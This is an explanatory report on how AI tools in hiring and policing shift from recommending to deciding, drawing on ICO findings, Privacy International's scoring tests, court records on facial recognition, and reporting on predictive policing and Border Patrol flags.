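# From AI recommendations to automated decisions in hiring and policing: how the shift happens and what it does to human oversight

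## What is the difference between an AI that advises and an AI that decides?

In automated decision-making, software determines what happens to a person without a human judging that person's case. In decision support, software informs a human, who makes the judgment. Employers and police forces have mostly adopted machine learning as decision support. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which software derives its own rules from past examples. The software ranks applicants or picks a face out of a crowd, and a recruiter or an officer decides what to do next. In practice, the human's role often shrinks, sometimes until the software's output determines the outcome.

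A *recommendation* is an output, such as a score, rank, flag or match, that a person should weigh before deciding. An *automated decision* is an outcome for a person that follows from a system's output without a human judging the case. A process is *automated in practice* if it formally includes a human step but the system's output settles the outcome. Data protection law in the EU and the UK uses the term "solely automated" for a decision made without meaningful human involvement.

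The same program can advise or decide, and organisations can be wrong about which it is doing. During 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, contacted 37 employers about their recruitment software. Most thought it unlikely that they were automating decisions. In the *Introduction* to its report *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO concluded that 16 of them probably were. The ICO had sought out employers whose privacy notices or suppliers' case studies hinted at automation, so the figure doesn't show how common the practice is.

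### From application to rejection

An applicant sends in a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. Some employers begin with "kill questions", which are yes-or-no questions such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the UK. The software rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO does not count this as a decision, because the software enforces a fixed rule and evaluates nothing about the candidate. Its *Key findings* chapter describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. Everyone who meets the basic requirements takes an assessment of the personality traits the company wants.

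The software turns the answers into a "fit" score. The recruiter has already set weights for the features that suit the role, such as being adaptable or resourceful, as the ICO explains in *Meaningful human involvement*. Setting the weights is a human choice that affects every applicant, but the recruiter makes it before anyone applies, so it cannot correct the tool's misjudgment of a particular person.

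Scores rank the candidates, and a *threshold* is the score at which a system or its user treats people differently. According to the ICO's guide for applicants, *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), high scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager, while the system may reject someone below the threshold before a recruiter can look at their application.

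An applicant with a low score may therefore be rejected without ever dealing with a person who could change the result. UK law gives that applicant a right to contest the decision and ask for a human review, but applicants are unlikely to use it unless they know that software made the decision.

The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a less clear-cut case. A tool scores 500 CVs overnight and shortlists ten, and the manager glances at the list and invites all ten to interview. The manager has at least seen those ten names, but nobody has considered the other 490 people.

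### From a face in the crowd to an arrest

Police software is more varied. In *New Technology, Old Injustice* (2025), Ferris and Lyall distinguish place-based prediction, which scores locations by how likely a crime is there, from person-based prediction, which scores people by how likely they are to commit a crime or be the victim of one. Most of the European systems they describe use older statistical methods rather than machine learning, but this makes little difference to who decides. Other tools look for a match with a person or thing the police already want to find. One of these is live facial recognition, and a court has clearly set out its steps.

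In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe how London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition. Officers choose a place and compile a watchlist. The software converts each watchlist photograph into a set of numbers, does the same for every face that comes within range of the camera, and calculates a similarity score. If the score is below a pre-set threshold, the software blurs the face on the operator's screen and immediately deletes its numbers. If the score exceeds the threshold, the software raises an alert.

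Up to this point no officer has considered the passer-by. Specially trained officers then compare the two images, judge whether the match is "viable" and decide whether to act. If they approach the person, they can let them go after a few questions or make an arrest. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes an alert in Victoria, central London, after which officers questioned a man briefly and let him go. The police later said that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions and that there was no arrest warrant.

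A police alert gives people more chances to change the outcome than a hiring score does, but officers may not use them. On 23 February 2024, under an earlier version of the policy, the software matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Holgate and Farbey record that the officers doubted the match. The officers still detained Thompson, questioned him and made him prove his identity, and they threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

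### What a score is

Developers train a machine-learning tool on past cases with known outcomes, such as past recruits' applications and later appraisals. The tool finds combinations of features associated with good outcomes and scores new applicants by how far they share them. In *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?*, the ICO calls this kind of output a "statistically informed guess" about something that may be true of a person now or later.

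Suppose that 40% of all past applicants who scored 40 out of 100 would have done the job well. (Many commercial scores only rank people and carry no such guarantee.) An employer that rejects 1,000 applicants with that score turns away about 400 people who would have done the job well. These are *false rejections*. The score was accurate for the group but could not be used to identify those 400. The employer will probably never find out who they were, because nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have performed.

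Policing has the opposite problem, the *false flag*, in which a system marks out a person, vehicle or place for police attention without good cause. When targets are rare, even accurate software can produce more false alerts than correct ones. For example, if 50,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist, software that recognises nine of the ten and wrongly matches one in every 5,000 of the others will produce nine correct alerts and about ten false ones. An officer should therefore think any one alert slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

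The Metropolitan Police report a much better record. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force made 962 arrests following deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. It counted ten people whom the system had falsely flagged, eight of them Black. Officers never stopped four of the ten and spoke to each of the others for less than five minutes. Ten cases are too few to judge reliably how well officers filter out errors.

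Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases another. If an employer requires a higher score for an interview, it interviews fewer unsuitable candidates but wrongly rejects more suitable ones. A higher threshold for police alerts means that fewer innocent passers-by are flagged and more wanted people are missed. Whoever sets the threshold makes this choice for everyone the system scores, usually before the first case.

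### Levels of automation

Engineers who worked on cockpits and control rooms had to think about how to divide work between people and machines long before recruiters did. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree.

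The scale for the choice of action has ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. From level 7 up, the computer acts by itself. At level 7 it then always informs the human, at level 8 it does so only if asked, and at level 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it ignores the human.

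The two processes above divide up as follows.

| Function | Hiring tool with a threshold | Live facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software collects CVs and test answers | Officers compile the watchlist; cameras capture every face in range |
| Analysing it | Software scores each applicant | Software scores each face for similarity |
| Choosing what to do | Software rejects those below the threshold; a manager chooses among the rest | Software raises an alert; an officer decides whether to approach |
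| Acting | Software sends rejections; a manager holds interviews | Officers stop, question or arrest |

In both columns of the table, a person takes the last step for at least some of the people affected, after the software has done nearly all the analysis. The manager who picks from ten names makes a real choice, but only among applicants the tool has not rejected. The same tool can also operate at two levels at once, at about level 3 for the applicants it shortlists and at level 7 or above for those it rejects.

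The scale does not measure how much thought goes into an approval, so a manager who approves every suggestion unread still counts as level 5. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect equivalent to an automated one. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. The EDPS proposes that organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should presume automation and arrange their oversight accordingly, though it does not conclude that every recommendation system is an automated decision-maker.

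### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents more often use a cruder vocabulary. With a *human in the loop*, a person must act before each decision takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts alone while a person monitors it and can step in. With a *human out of the loop*, the system runs with no human involved at the time. *Automated decision-making* (2022), a conceptual paper comparing the three arrangements, treats speed as one factor favouring leaving the human out.

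Police policies on facial recognition put a human in the loop. British Transport Police (2026) promise that there will "always be a human being making the decision to engage" with a possible match. A recruitment system that sends rejections at midnight unless a recruiter intervenes would have a human on the loop. If no recruiter could see the list of planned rejections, humans would be out of the loop.

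However, *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, points out that the phrase "in the loop" is ambiguous because many people who use it don't specify which loop they mean. The officer at the camera van is involved in deciding whether to stop someone, but not in scoring each face. Similarly, a recruiter can be involved in every interview without being involved in any rejection.

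### Three routes from advice to decision

An organisation can automate a decision *by design*, by setting software to act on its own output. The clearest example is automatically rejecting applicants who score below a threshold. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 HR and talent professionals in the UK in which 37% automated rejections entirely. Zinc, which sells background checks, ran the survey, so the figure is a rough indication at best.

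An AI that advises can also become one that decides *by rule*, when the organisation keeps the human reviewer but tells them to follow the output. In an example from outside hiring and policing, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override its recommendations. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

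The remaining route is *habit*, where staff gradually stop checking without anyone ordering the change. The ICO describes a manager who sees every candidate's answers beside a red, amber or green rating and was trained to review all of the scores. In practice, the manager reviews the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those red rejections as solely automated, although a human clicked the button each time. It contrasts this with a recruiter who goes through every candidate's score and answers, with the CVs to hand, before deciding.

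Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex reviewed the Metropolitan Police's early facial recognition trials in 2019. Computer Weekly reports that they found a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to engage the people the system had matched, even when the match was wrong. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the general tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it.

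Habit is the hardest of the three to detect from outside. A threshold appears in the software's settings and an instruction may be preserved in an email, but a manager who has stopped reading leaves the same record as one who reads everything and agrees. A high rate of agreement alone doesn't show that people have stopped checking, because people who carefully check good advice will also follow it often. The EDPS nevertheless treats the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in northern England introduced in 2017 to estimate suspects' risk of reoffending, as a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed its recommendation.

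### Why compare hiring with policing

Employers exercise private power and can refuse someone a job, while police officers act for the state and can detain a person by force. Recruiters and officers both focus on high scorers, who may get a job in hiring but face a stop in policing. A wrongful rejection therefore usually goes unnoticed, while a false flag can lead to a stop that at least the person stopped will notice. A UK employer that automates a decision must tell the applicant so and explain how the tool works. Someone stopped by police will often hear a reason on the spot, but it may not be the real one. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, Associated Press, 2025) describes a US programme in which cameras record number plates, an algorithm flags unusual journeys for human inspection, and federal agents may then tip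 off local police. In February 2025 an officer in Kingsville, Texas, pulled over a delivery driver, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, for driving at 50 miles per hour in a 45 zone. Border Patrol had asked for the stop. The officer found no contraband but arrested the driver on suspicion of money laundering because of the cash in the truck, and prosecutors never brought charges.

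## How does a hiring tool go from ranking applicants to rejecting them?

Recruiters describe hiring as a funnel with five stages: designing the job, finding candidates (known as sourcing), screening applications, interviewing and making an offer. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) listed the AI features of common hiring products and found some at every stage except the offer. According to the ICO, employers mostly use such software early, before an applicant has dealt with anyone in person.

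### What the software does at each stage

Employers can use generative AI to draft job advertisements. Some recruiters also record the hiring manager talking about the role and have a chatbot turn the transcript into a list of requirements, interview questions and a scoring guide for interviewers. These documents later affect which applicants look strong.

At the sourcing stage, search tools filter databases of people who may never have heard of the vacancy. This kind of search was the most common AI feature Surati and colleagues found, and it existed before ChatGPT. People the search leaves out don't apply, so nobody counts them as rejected.

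Screening deals with the applications themselves. Knock-out questions, the "kill questions" described earlier, remove people who lack a basic requirement. Matching tools compare a CV with the job description and score the fit as a percentage or out of ten. Other tools score personality questionnaires, game-like behavioural tests or written answers to a chatbot. The ICO found that employers used such tools mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for early-career jobs, where applicants have little experience to put on a CV.

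Some employers now use agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little human intervention. An agent might search for candidates, read their CVs and pass a few candidates to a recruiter. One senior recruiter told Surati and colleagues that her agent had approved 15% of candidates and that she could "almost blindly" move them on to an interview.

Much interview software takes notes and writes summaries. Some products also use a synthetic interviewer to ask questions, and score the answers. The ICO saw tools that assess the language, tone and content of a candidate's speech to predict personality, but it saw no employer using emotion detection. In Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Insights Report*, 23% of 1,000 US hiring managers said that AI conducts preliminary interviews, and 35% said that it screens or ranks applications.

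People still make the offers, as People Matters' *52% of recruiters use AI tools* reports, citing a study by Willo, which sells interview software. An employer can therefore truthfully say that a person chose everyone it hired, even if software rejected most of the other applicants.

### How a score becomes a rejection

Some tools learn from the records of past recruits. Others give the CV and the job description to a general-purpose language model, which returns a number and a short explanation. One recruiter in the Surati study does this herself by asking ChatGPT for the percentage match between the two documents.

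The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* gives the example of an employer whose tool scores every applicant for fit and emails a scripted rejection to anyone below a threshold. The tool ranks the rest by score. Hiring managers invite the people at the top to an interview and reject the others by hand, without considering every application. The ICO classes both sets of rejections as automated decisions. It doesn't class the decisions about people who reach a face-to-face interview as automated, because a manager appoints or rejects them based on that meeting.

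A ranked list rejects applicants below a threshold, just as a preset minimum score does, but this is harder to see because nobody enters the threshold in the software. If a manager has time to read only 50 applications, the fiftieth applicant's score is the threshold for that vacancy. If twice as many people apply for the next vacancy, the threshold will usually rise, although nobody has changed a setting.

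Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are suitable. The tool shortlists 50 people, of whom 30 are suitable, and the recruiters read only those 50 applications. If the recruiters judge all 50 perfectly, they will override the tool by turning down the 20 unsuitable people on the shortlist. But they can't override its rejection of the other 70 suitable people, because they never read those applications.

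The recruiters would have little reason to suspect a problem, because three in five people on their list are suitable, compared with one in ten of all applicants. If a recruiter checked some of the other 950 applications, only about one in 14 would come from a suitable person. The recruiter would have to read many of them to discover that the tool had missed most of the suitable applicants.

Recruiters who had time to read only 50 of the 1,000 applications, and picked them at random, would find about five of the 100 suitable people and miss the other 95. The tool does much better, and an employer with ten vacancies might be very happy with it. But the employer couldn't claim that a person had judged all 1,000 applicants.

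### How consistent are the scores?

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* gives reasons to doubt the example's assumption that the tool would produce the same shortlist every time. In January and February 2026 the campaign group tested two recruitment products, Manatal and Talenteria. For both a technologist's job and a legal officer's, its researchers set up ten identical listings and ten applicants with identical CVs, and sent one applicant to each listing.

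On Talenteria, the same legal CV scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the same technologist's CV scored from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologists a 28% match, though the other two got different scores. The researchers also read identical scripted answers to Talenteria's AI interviewer, and the scores for the legal job ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

With a threshold of 6, an employer would interview some copies of the legal CV and reject others. When the researchers set that threshold on Talenteria, the software didn't apply it reliably either. It moved two technologists who had scored 2.83 to the "reject" folder but not others with the same score.

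Both products also favoured CVs written by ChatGPT over those written by people, even though one ChatGPT version had placeholder text in place of the applicant's degree. The researchers had based the ChatGPT CVs on the wording of the job descriptions, so the products may have rewarded matching keywords, as Privacy International suggests. If so, a person who copied phrases from the advertisement would also have gained.

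In one test, a knock-out question on Talenteria asked which programming languages the applicant knew, and the researchers entered Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript as the expected answer. An applicant who listed Rust, JavaScript, C++, Python and SQL got one star out of four and the label "No match". The ICO's view that knock-out questions aren't decisions applies to fixed yes-or-no rules. Software that marks a written answer evaluates it, so an employer that used it to reject people could hardly rely on that view. Talenteria replied that it intends these questions for strict requirements, such as a licence or permission to work in a country.

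Privacy International tested only two products, using free trials and a handful of CVs. It didn't ask human recruiters to score the same CVs, and it acknowledges that people are inconsistent too. Talenteria says it has since updated its AI models and scoring, and that recruiters can now override a match score, which they couldn't do during the tests. Manatal didn't respond. The tests are good evidence that luck can affect a score, but they can't show how often it does across the industry.

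### What the ICO found

Inconsistent scores would matter less if recruiters used them only as a rough guide. For *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded from this evidence that the employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions, although most believed they were using the scores only as a rough guide. They generally explained that hiring managers reviewed the scores, usually on a dashboard, and selected candidates by hand.

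The regulator based this conclusion largely on how managers treated low scorers. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at these applicants' scores or answers. Employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications.

The red, amber and green case described earlier shows that this can happen even when an employer has trained its manager to review every score. The manager weighed the successful candidates' scores, profiles and answers, but for the red candidates only clicked to confirm what the software had indicated. Most of the manager's attention therefore went to the successful candidates, even though a manager can only correct a wrongly low score by reviewing the low scorers.

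More diligent managers would not fully solve this problem. The ICO accepts that employers buy these tools to reduce human labour. It found the conflict between efficiency and human involvement most noticeable when employers rejected people. In the invented example, properly reading the other 950 applications would use up most of the time the tool saved.

Because many employers didn't realize they were automating decisions, they didn't fully inform applicants about it or set up the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on. In an earlier study, the ICO noted that many developers did not design or market their tools to automate hiring decisions.

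The ICO doesn't object to automated rejection if employers accept that the software is deciding and provide the safeguards. Otherwise, it wants a person to properly consider every candidate. *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that the 16 organisations the ICO considered likely to be automating decisions have committed to acting on its recommendations. Employers told the regulator that automation had shortened hiring times and improved staff retention, but the study did not cover outcomes, so it could not confirm this.

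For the same reason, the study can't show how many suitable people the employers turned away. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them. It also withheld the names of employers and products, so outsiders can't check its judgment of any particular case.

### Recruiters who feel in charge

Even when a manager considers an applicant carefully, software may have shaped the material the manager sees. Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 US recruiters and other people involved in hiring, for about an hour each, between September and December 2025. The interviewees overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. One recruitment director said that his organisation did not use AI for "real decisions". Yet he had Google's Gemini transcribe conversations with hiring managers, and his team used AI to turn the transcripts into interview questions and rubrics,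 which he said needed little further work.

Another recruiter used AI to summarise candidates' interview answers and passed the summaries to the hiring manager. Transcripts were available, but he said people very rarely checked them. The researchers call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring. If an employer combined the two recruiters' practices, the hiring manager would read an AI summary of a candidate's answers to AI-written questions and mark it against an AI-written rubric. The manager could still choose anyone, but software would have supplied both the evidence and the standard for judging it.

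The recruitment director said his team had assessed candidates using an AI-generated rubric that nobody had checked. One item, about seventh on the list, didn't belong, and the interviewers had asked no questions about it. The team didn't notice, so they ranked candidates inappropriately. A human made the final decision, so checking for that would not have caught the error.

The recruiter whose agent approved 15% of candidates said she still felt in control, because she was responsible and the bot did only what she told it to. She may well be responsible for the result without having examined it. Another recruiter said she didn't necessarily double-check whom her AI filter had removed, because she trusted it.

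Many of the interviewees had not freely chosen to work this way. One employer had set every department a goal of using more AI, and some recruiters feared falling behind colleagues or competitors. Recruiters also said that applicants were using AI to apply for jobs they were plainly unsuited to, and the extra applications gave recruiters another reason to filter with AI.

The large number of polished applications also made recruiters suspicious of CVs that matched a job too well. An applicant who asks ChatGPT to tailor a CV might therefore do well with the software, as in Privacy International's tests, but then put off the recruiter. Several recruiters fell back on gut instinct and cultural fit, which the researchers worry could bring back biases that employers hoped AI would remove. AI may have helped in another case they report, where a chief executive was reluctant to hire an applicant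 because someone on her team already knew the person, but reconsidered after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant.

The study also found signs of *deskilling*, the loss of abilities that people no longer practise. The same chief executive balked at reading CVs by hand and compared it to reading a book. A recruiter with one year's experience was trying to depend less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. Another recruiter had AI write her screening questions about unfamiliar technologies and felt that she was just reading from a prompter. A recruiter who can't assess candidates without the tool will struggle to notice when it is wrong. But some interviewees had learned from AI, including one who used ChatGPT to teach herself Excel formulas. Interviews can't measure how much skill anyone has lost, so researchers would have to test recruiters' judgment over time.

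Recruiters accepted these drawbacks for efficiency gains that the researchers judged marginal. One interviewee said that AI saved 60% of the working day. Others spent time writing prompts, repeating searches by hand and investigating whether applicants were real. Most of the quoted remarks about disappointing overall results come from a single recruiter, so they are weak evidence about the industry. But a larger survey by the job site CV-Library also found disappointing results. IT Brief UK reports that 83% of the recruiters surveyed used AI to speed up hiring, but only 36% said that it did.

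Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people through LinkedIn to find 19 of their interviewees, and they looked for people who had used generative AI in hiring. All the interviewees were in the US and described their work from memory, and three withheld details because of company policy. The study is therefore better evidence of how recruiters can lose control without noticing than of how many have lost it.

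### How many employers reject applicants unread?

There is no reliable figure for how common this is. Survey results range from 6% to about three-quarters, and most come from companies with something to sell. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, the Resume Genius report and a set of recruiter interviews by Enhancv all come from companies that help people write CVs. CPA Practice Advisor and HR Dive reported a survey by Resume.org, a careers site. The main UK figure, cited by the ICO, comes from the background-check company Zinc, and The Global Recruiter's *AI used by 73 per cent of Recruiters* gives more of Zinc's results.

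| Survey | Who answered | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyPerfectResume, March 2026 | 1,000 US HR staff | 65% said AI rejects applicants before a person sees them; 14% said it rejects more than half | Doesn't separate knock-out rules from scoring |
| Resume Genius, 2026 | 1,000 US hiring managers | 6% said AI can advance or reject people with limited human review; 19% said it screens some out using rules set by humans | Leaves "limited" review undefined |
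| Resume.org, August 2025 | Nearly 1,400 full-time workers | 35% said AI can reject people at any stage and 39% only at CV screening; 26% required human oversight of every rejection | These figures cover only companies that already use AI |
| Zinc, October 2025 | 1,000 UK HR and talent staff | 37% automate rejections entirely | May include automatic emails sent after a person has decided |
| Enhancv, 2025 | 25 US recruiters | 2 automatically rejected people based on the content of their CVs | Tiny sample |

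The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap between 65% and 6%. MyPerfectResume's figure can include a company whose software turns away everyone without a work permit. Resume Genius gave its respondents a separate option for rules that humans had set. Together, the two Resume Genius figures suggest that AI screens people out at about a quarter of companies, mostly by following such rules. SHRM, an American association for HR professionals, quotes an HR software executive as saying that many recruiters automate rejection emails based on simple criteria such as location, but that AI rarely makes nuanced hiring decisions on its own.

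SHRM surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025, and only 27% said their organisations used AI in recruiting. If that is roughly right for US employers in general, AI can't be rejecting applicants at 65% of them. Other estimates of AI use are much higher, and even Resume Genius's own figures differ. In June 2026 it found that 58% of hiring managers used AI to screen CVs, compared with 35% in its other 2026 report.

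The share of applicants screened by AI is probably larger than the share of employers that use it, because large employers tend to receive more applications and seem more likely to use AI. Survale's *Into the Great AI Unknown We Go* reports results from a 2025 survey of employers that had chosen to take part in a study of how they treat candidates. In North America, 46% of those with at least 2,500 employees used AI to screen, match or rank applications, compared with 20% of smaller ones.

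In the MyPerfectResume survey, 47% of employers said that AI may have filtered out candidates they would have advanced. They can't be sure, because nobody read those applications.

Survale insists that applicants are wrong to believe AI is screening them out. That may be true of most employers' settings, but a survey about settings would miss the manager in the ICO's case study, who personally rejected every candidate rated red. That manager could have told a pollster that AI ranks the candidates and humans make all the final decisions, as 32% of Resume Genius's respondents did. To count such rejections, researchers would need records of whether someone opened each application before rejecting it, and for how long.

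## How does a police prediction or flag turn into a stop, a raid or an arrest?

Police software can direct officers to a place, a person or a vehicle. An officer then has to turn that output into a patrol, a visit, a stop or an arrest. The officer should also add something the software did not supply, usually facts about the person.

| Kind of system | Output | Decision it feeds | What the officer should add |
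|---|---|---|---|
| Place-based prediction | Small areas where crime is more likely | Where to patrol | What people there are actually doing |
| Person-based prediction | A risk score or ranked list of people | Whom to watch, visit or offer help | Current knowledge of the person, and grounds for any stop |
| Pattern flag | A vehicle or person whose travel or spending looks unusual | Whom to pull over | A lawful reason for the stop, and evidence of a crime before any arrest |
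| Address and identity tools | A likely address or a possible name | Where to raid and whom to detain | Confirmation that this is the right person, and grounds for the arrest |

A place forecast leaves much to the officer's judgment. It doesn't single anyone out, and an officer who sees nothing suspicious in the area can drive on. A pattern flag picks out one driver before the officer has seen the car, so the officer may only have to find a reason to stop it.

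### PredPol and the Chicago list

The best-known place-based product, PredPol, grew out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles, and went on sale in 2012. It used the type, place and time of past reported crimes to draw boxes about 500 feet square on a map, showing officers where to spend their spare time during a shift.

There was some evidence that the algorithm worked. In trials published in 2015, George Mohler, Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues found that it predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did, and that patrols following its forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. Mohler and Brantingham were co-founders of the company.

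Later evaluations were less favourable. In 2019 the Los Angeles police department's inspector general found the data too inconsistent to show whether PredPol had reduced crime. The department dropped it the next year, citing cost. The Markup, a news site, compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes later reported there, and fewer than one in 200 matched. This doesn't prove that the software was useless, because a forecast for such a small area and a single shift will usually miss even if it beats chance. But an officer who suspected people because they were in a predicted area would nearly always have been wrong. The Plainfield police said they had hardly used the software.

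*Policing by Numbers*, by the law professor Elizabeth Joh (2014), opens its account of big data in policing with Chicago, whose Strategic Subject List scored people by how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. The city's police began a pilot in 2013 with a list of 426 people. In an evaluation for the research institute RAND, Jessica Saunders and colleagues found that commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the list. The people on it were no less likely than similar people to become victims of a shooting, but more likely to be arrested for one. The evaluators suspected that officers had used the list to look for suspects after shootings. If so, officers had turned a tool for preventing violence into a list of suspects without any change to the software.

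Later versions scored about 400,000 people. Chicago ended the programme in November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general reported that the scores had been unreliable, that officers had lacked proper training, and that arrests could count against people even if they never led to a conviction.

PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and bought some of its technology for its own patrol-planning product. In the National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), Joh expects prediction to become one part of a larger commercial platform that also draws on number-plate readers, video analysis, gunshot detection and social media. The most prominent recent US cases involve pooled data of this kind, but in systems that federal agencies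 run.

### Flags on driving patterns

The Border Patrol programme behind the Gutierrez Lugo stop relies on number-plate cameras, some hidden in roadside barrels. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the agency used the plate data to work out vehicles' usual "patterns of life" and to identify abnormal routes, including ones that seemed to avoid checkpoints. The reporters couldn't determine how the programme's algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround.

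Court records show more clearly what happens after a flag or tip. In 2022 Alek Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, and spent the night in a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border. In the morning he met a colleague and they drove to a business meeting. Border Patrol agents knew about the trip, the hotel and the colleague, and asked sheriff's deputies near San Antonio to stop Schott's car. The deputies held him by the road for more than an hour, searched the car and found nothing.

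Joel Babb, the deputy who stopped Schott, testified that he belonged to a WhatsApp group with federal agents. He knew that they watched travel patterns using plate scans and other technology, but he described the technology only as "a lot of toys". When officers stop a vehicle because of a tip but give another reason, they call it a "whisper" or "wall" stop, because the stated reason walls off the tip. Babb testified that the Texas traffic code offers thousands of reasons to stop a vehicle, and that in his reports he typically described such tips as "subsequent to prior knowledge". A supervisor or judge reading that phrase couldn't tell whether the knowledge came from an algorithm, an analyst or an informant.

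Commentators disagree about how large a part the software plays in choosing which vehicles to stop. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, writes that the system designates vehicles as suspicious and flags them for a stop. The ACLU of Maine, a civil liberties group, describes Border Patrol staff monitoring the data for movements that they themselves find suspicious. The group chats that Tau and Burke obtained fit the ACLU's account better, since agents and deputies were trading tips about quick trips to the border region. Both accounts could be true of a programme this large. Tau and Burke don't say whether an algorithm or an agent first picked out Schott.

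It is also unclear how often the flags are right. One former agent claimed an 85% success rate in finding contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. Another former official, from a different sector, knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. After searching Schott's car, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers took to mean that most searches find nothing. Outsiders can't check any of this because they don't even know how many people the agency has had stopped.

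Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, told Tau and Burke that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that it does so under a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework", federal law and the Constitution. It declined to describe specific operations, citing national security.

Some drivers are told that they were flagged. Laperruque relays an account, published by the ACLU's Jay Stanley, of a woman on a road trip across several states in September 2025. An officer who claimed to be with the FBI pulled her over and told her that her driving pattern had been flagged as suspicious.

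### Flags on financial activity

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that the Border Patrol also has Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which look for suspicious financial activity. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* describes how one of their tips led to Kyle Olson being stopped while driving across Montana in May.

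A Border Patrol analyst searched law enforcement databases and identified "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". The analyst reviewed Olson's criminal history and sent the information to a sergeant in the Montana Highway Patrol. The sergeant stopped Olson, giving an obstructed number plate as the official reason. Officers tested Olson's blood and charged him with driving under the influence. The authorities later added a charge of possessing marijuana with intent to distribute.

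Laperruque treats this as another case of an algorithm prompting police action. Gizmodo, however, mentions a human analyst and doesn't say what the software did, if anything. The analyst may have reviewed a flag from the software or found the pattern by hand. The marijuana charge also doesn't show whether the method works, because one stop can't show how many other drivers with similar finances had nothing illegal in the car.

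CBP wouldn't tell 404 Media which financial activity it monitors or whether it obtains warrants, saying that it doesn't discuss its analytical methods, data sources or targeting criteria. The reporters identified teams in two of the Border Patrol's 20 sectors, Spokane and Laredo, and CBP declined to say whether there are other teams.

Critics call this use of a traffic offence *parallel construction*, which means building a second, ordinary-looking account of an investigation to conceal how it began. A court that hears only about the obstructed plate will consider whether it was obstructed, but not whether the financial pattern was evidence of anything.

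### ELITE and the Oregon arrests

ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), a tool made by the data company Palantir, helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decide where to look for people to deport. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, published in January 2026 and based on internal ICE material, procurement records and sworn testimony, reported that the tool fills a map with potential targets and lets officers open a dossier on each one. The user guide, which 404 Media published in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, describes a "confidence score" for the person's address, based on data from the health department and other agencies. The score runs from 0 to 100, according to IBTimes UK.

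The score concerns whether an address is reliable. A score of 95 wouldn't make it more likely that the person there is in the country unlawfully, or that someone leaving the building is the person in the dossier.

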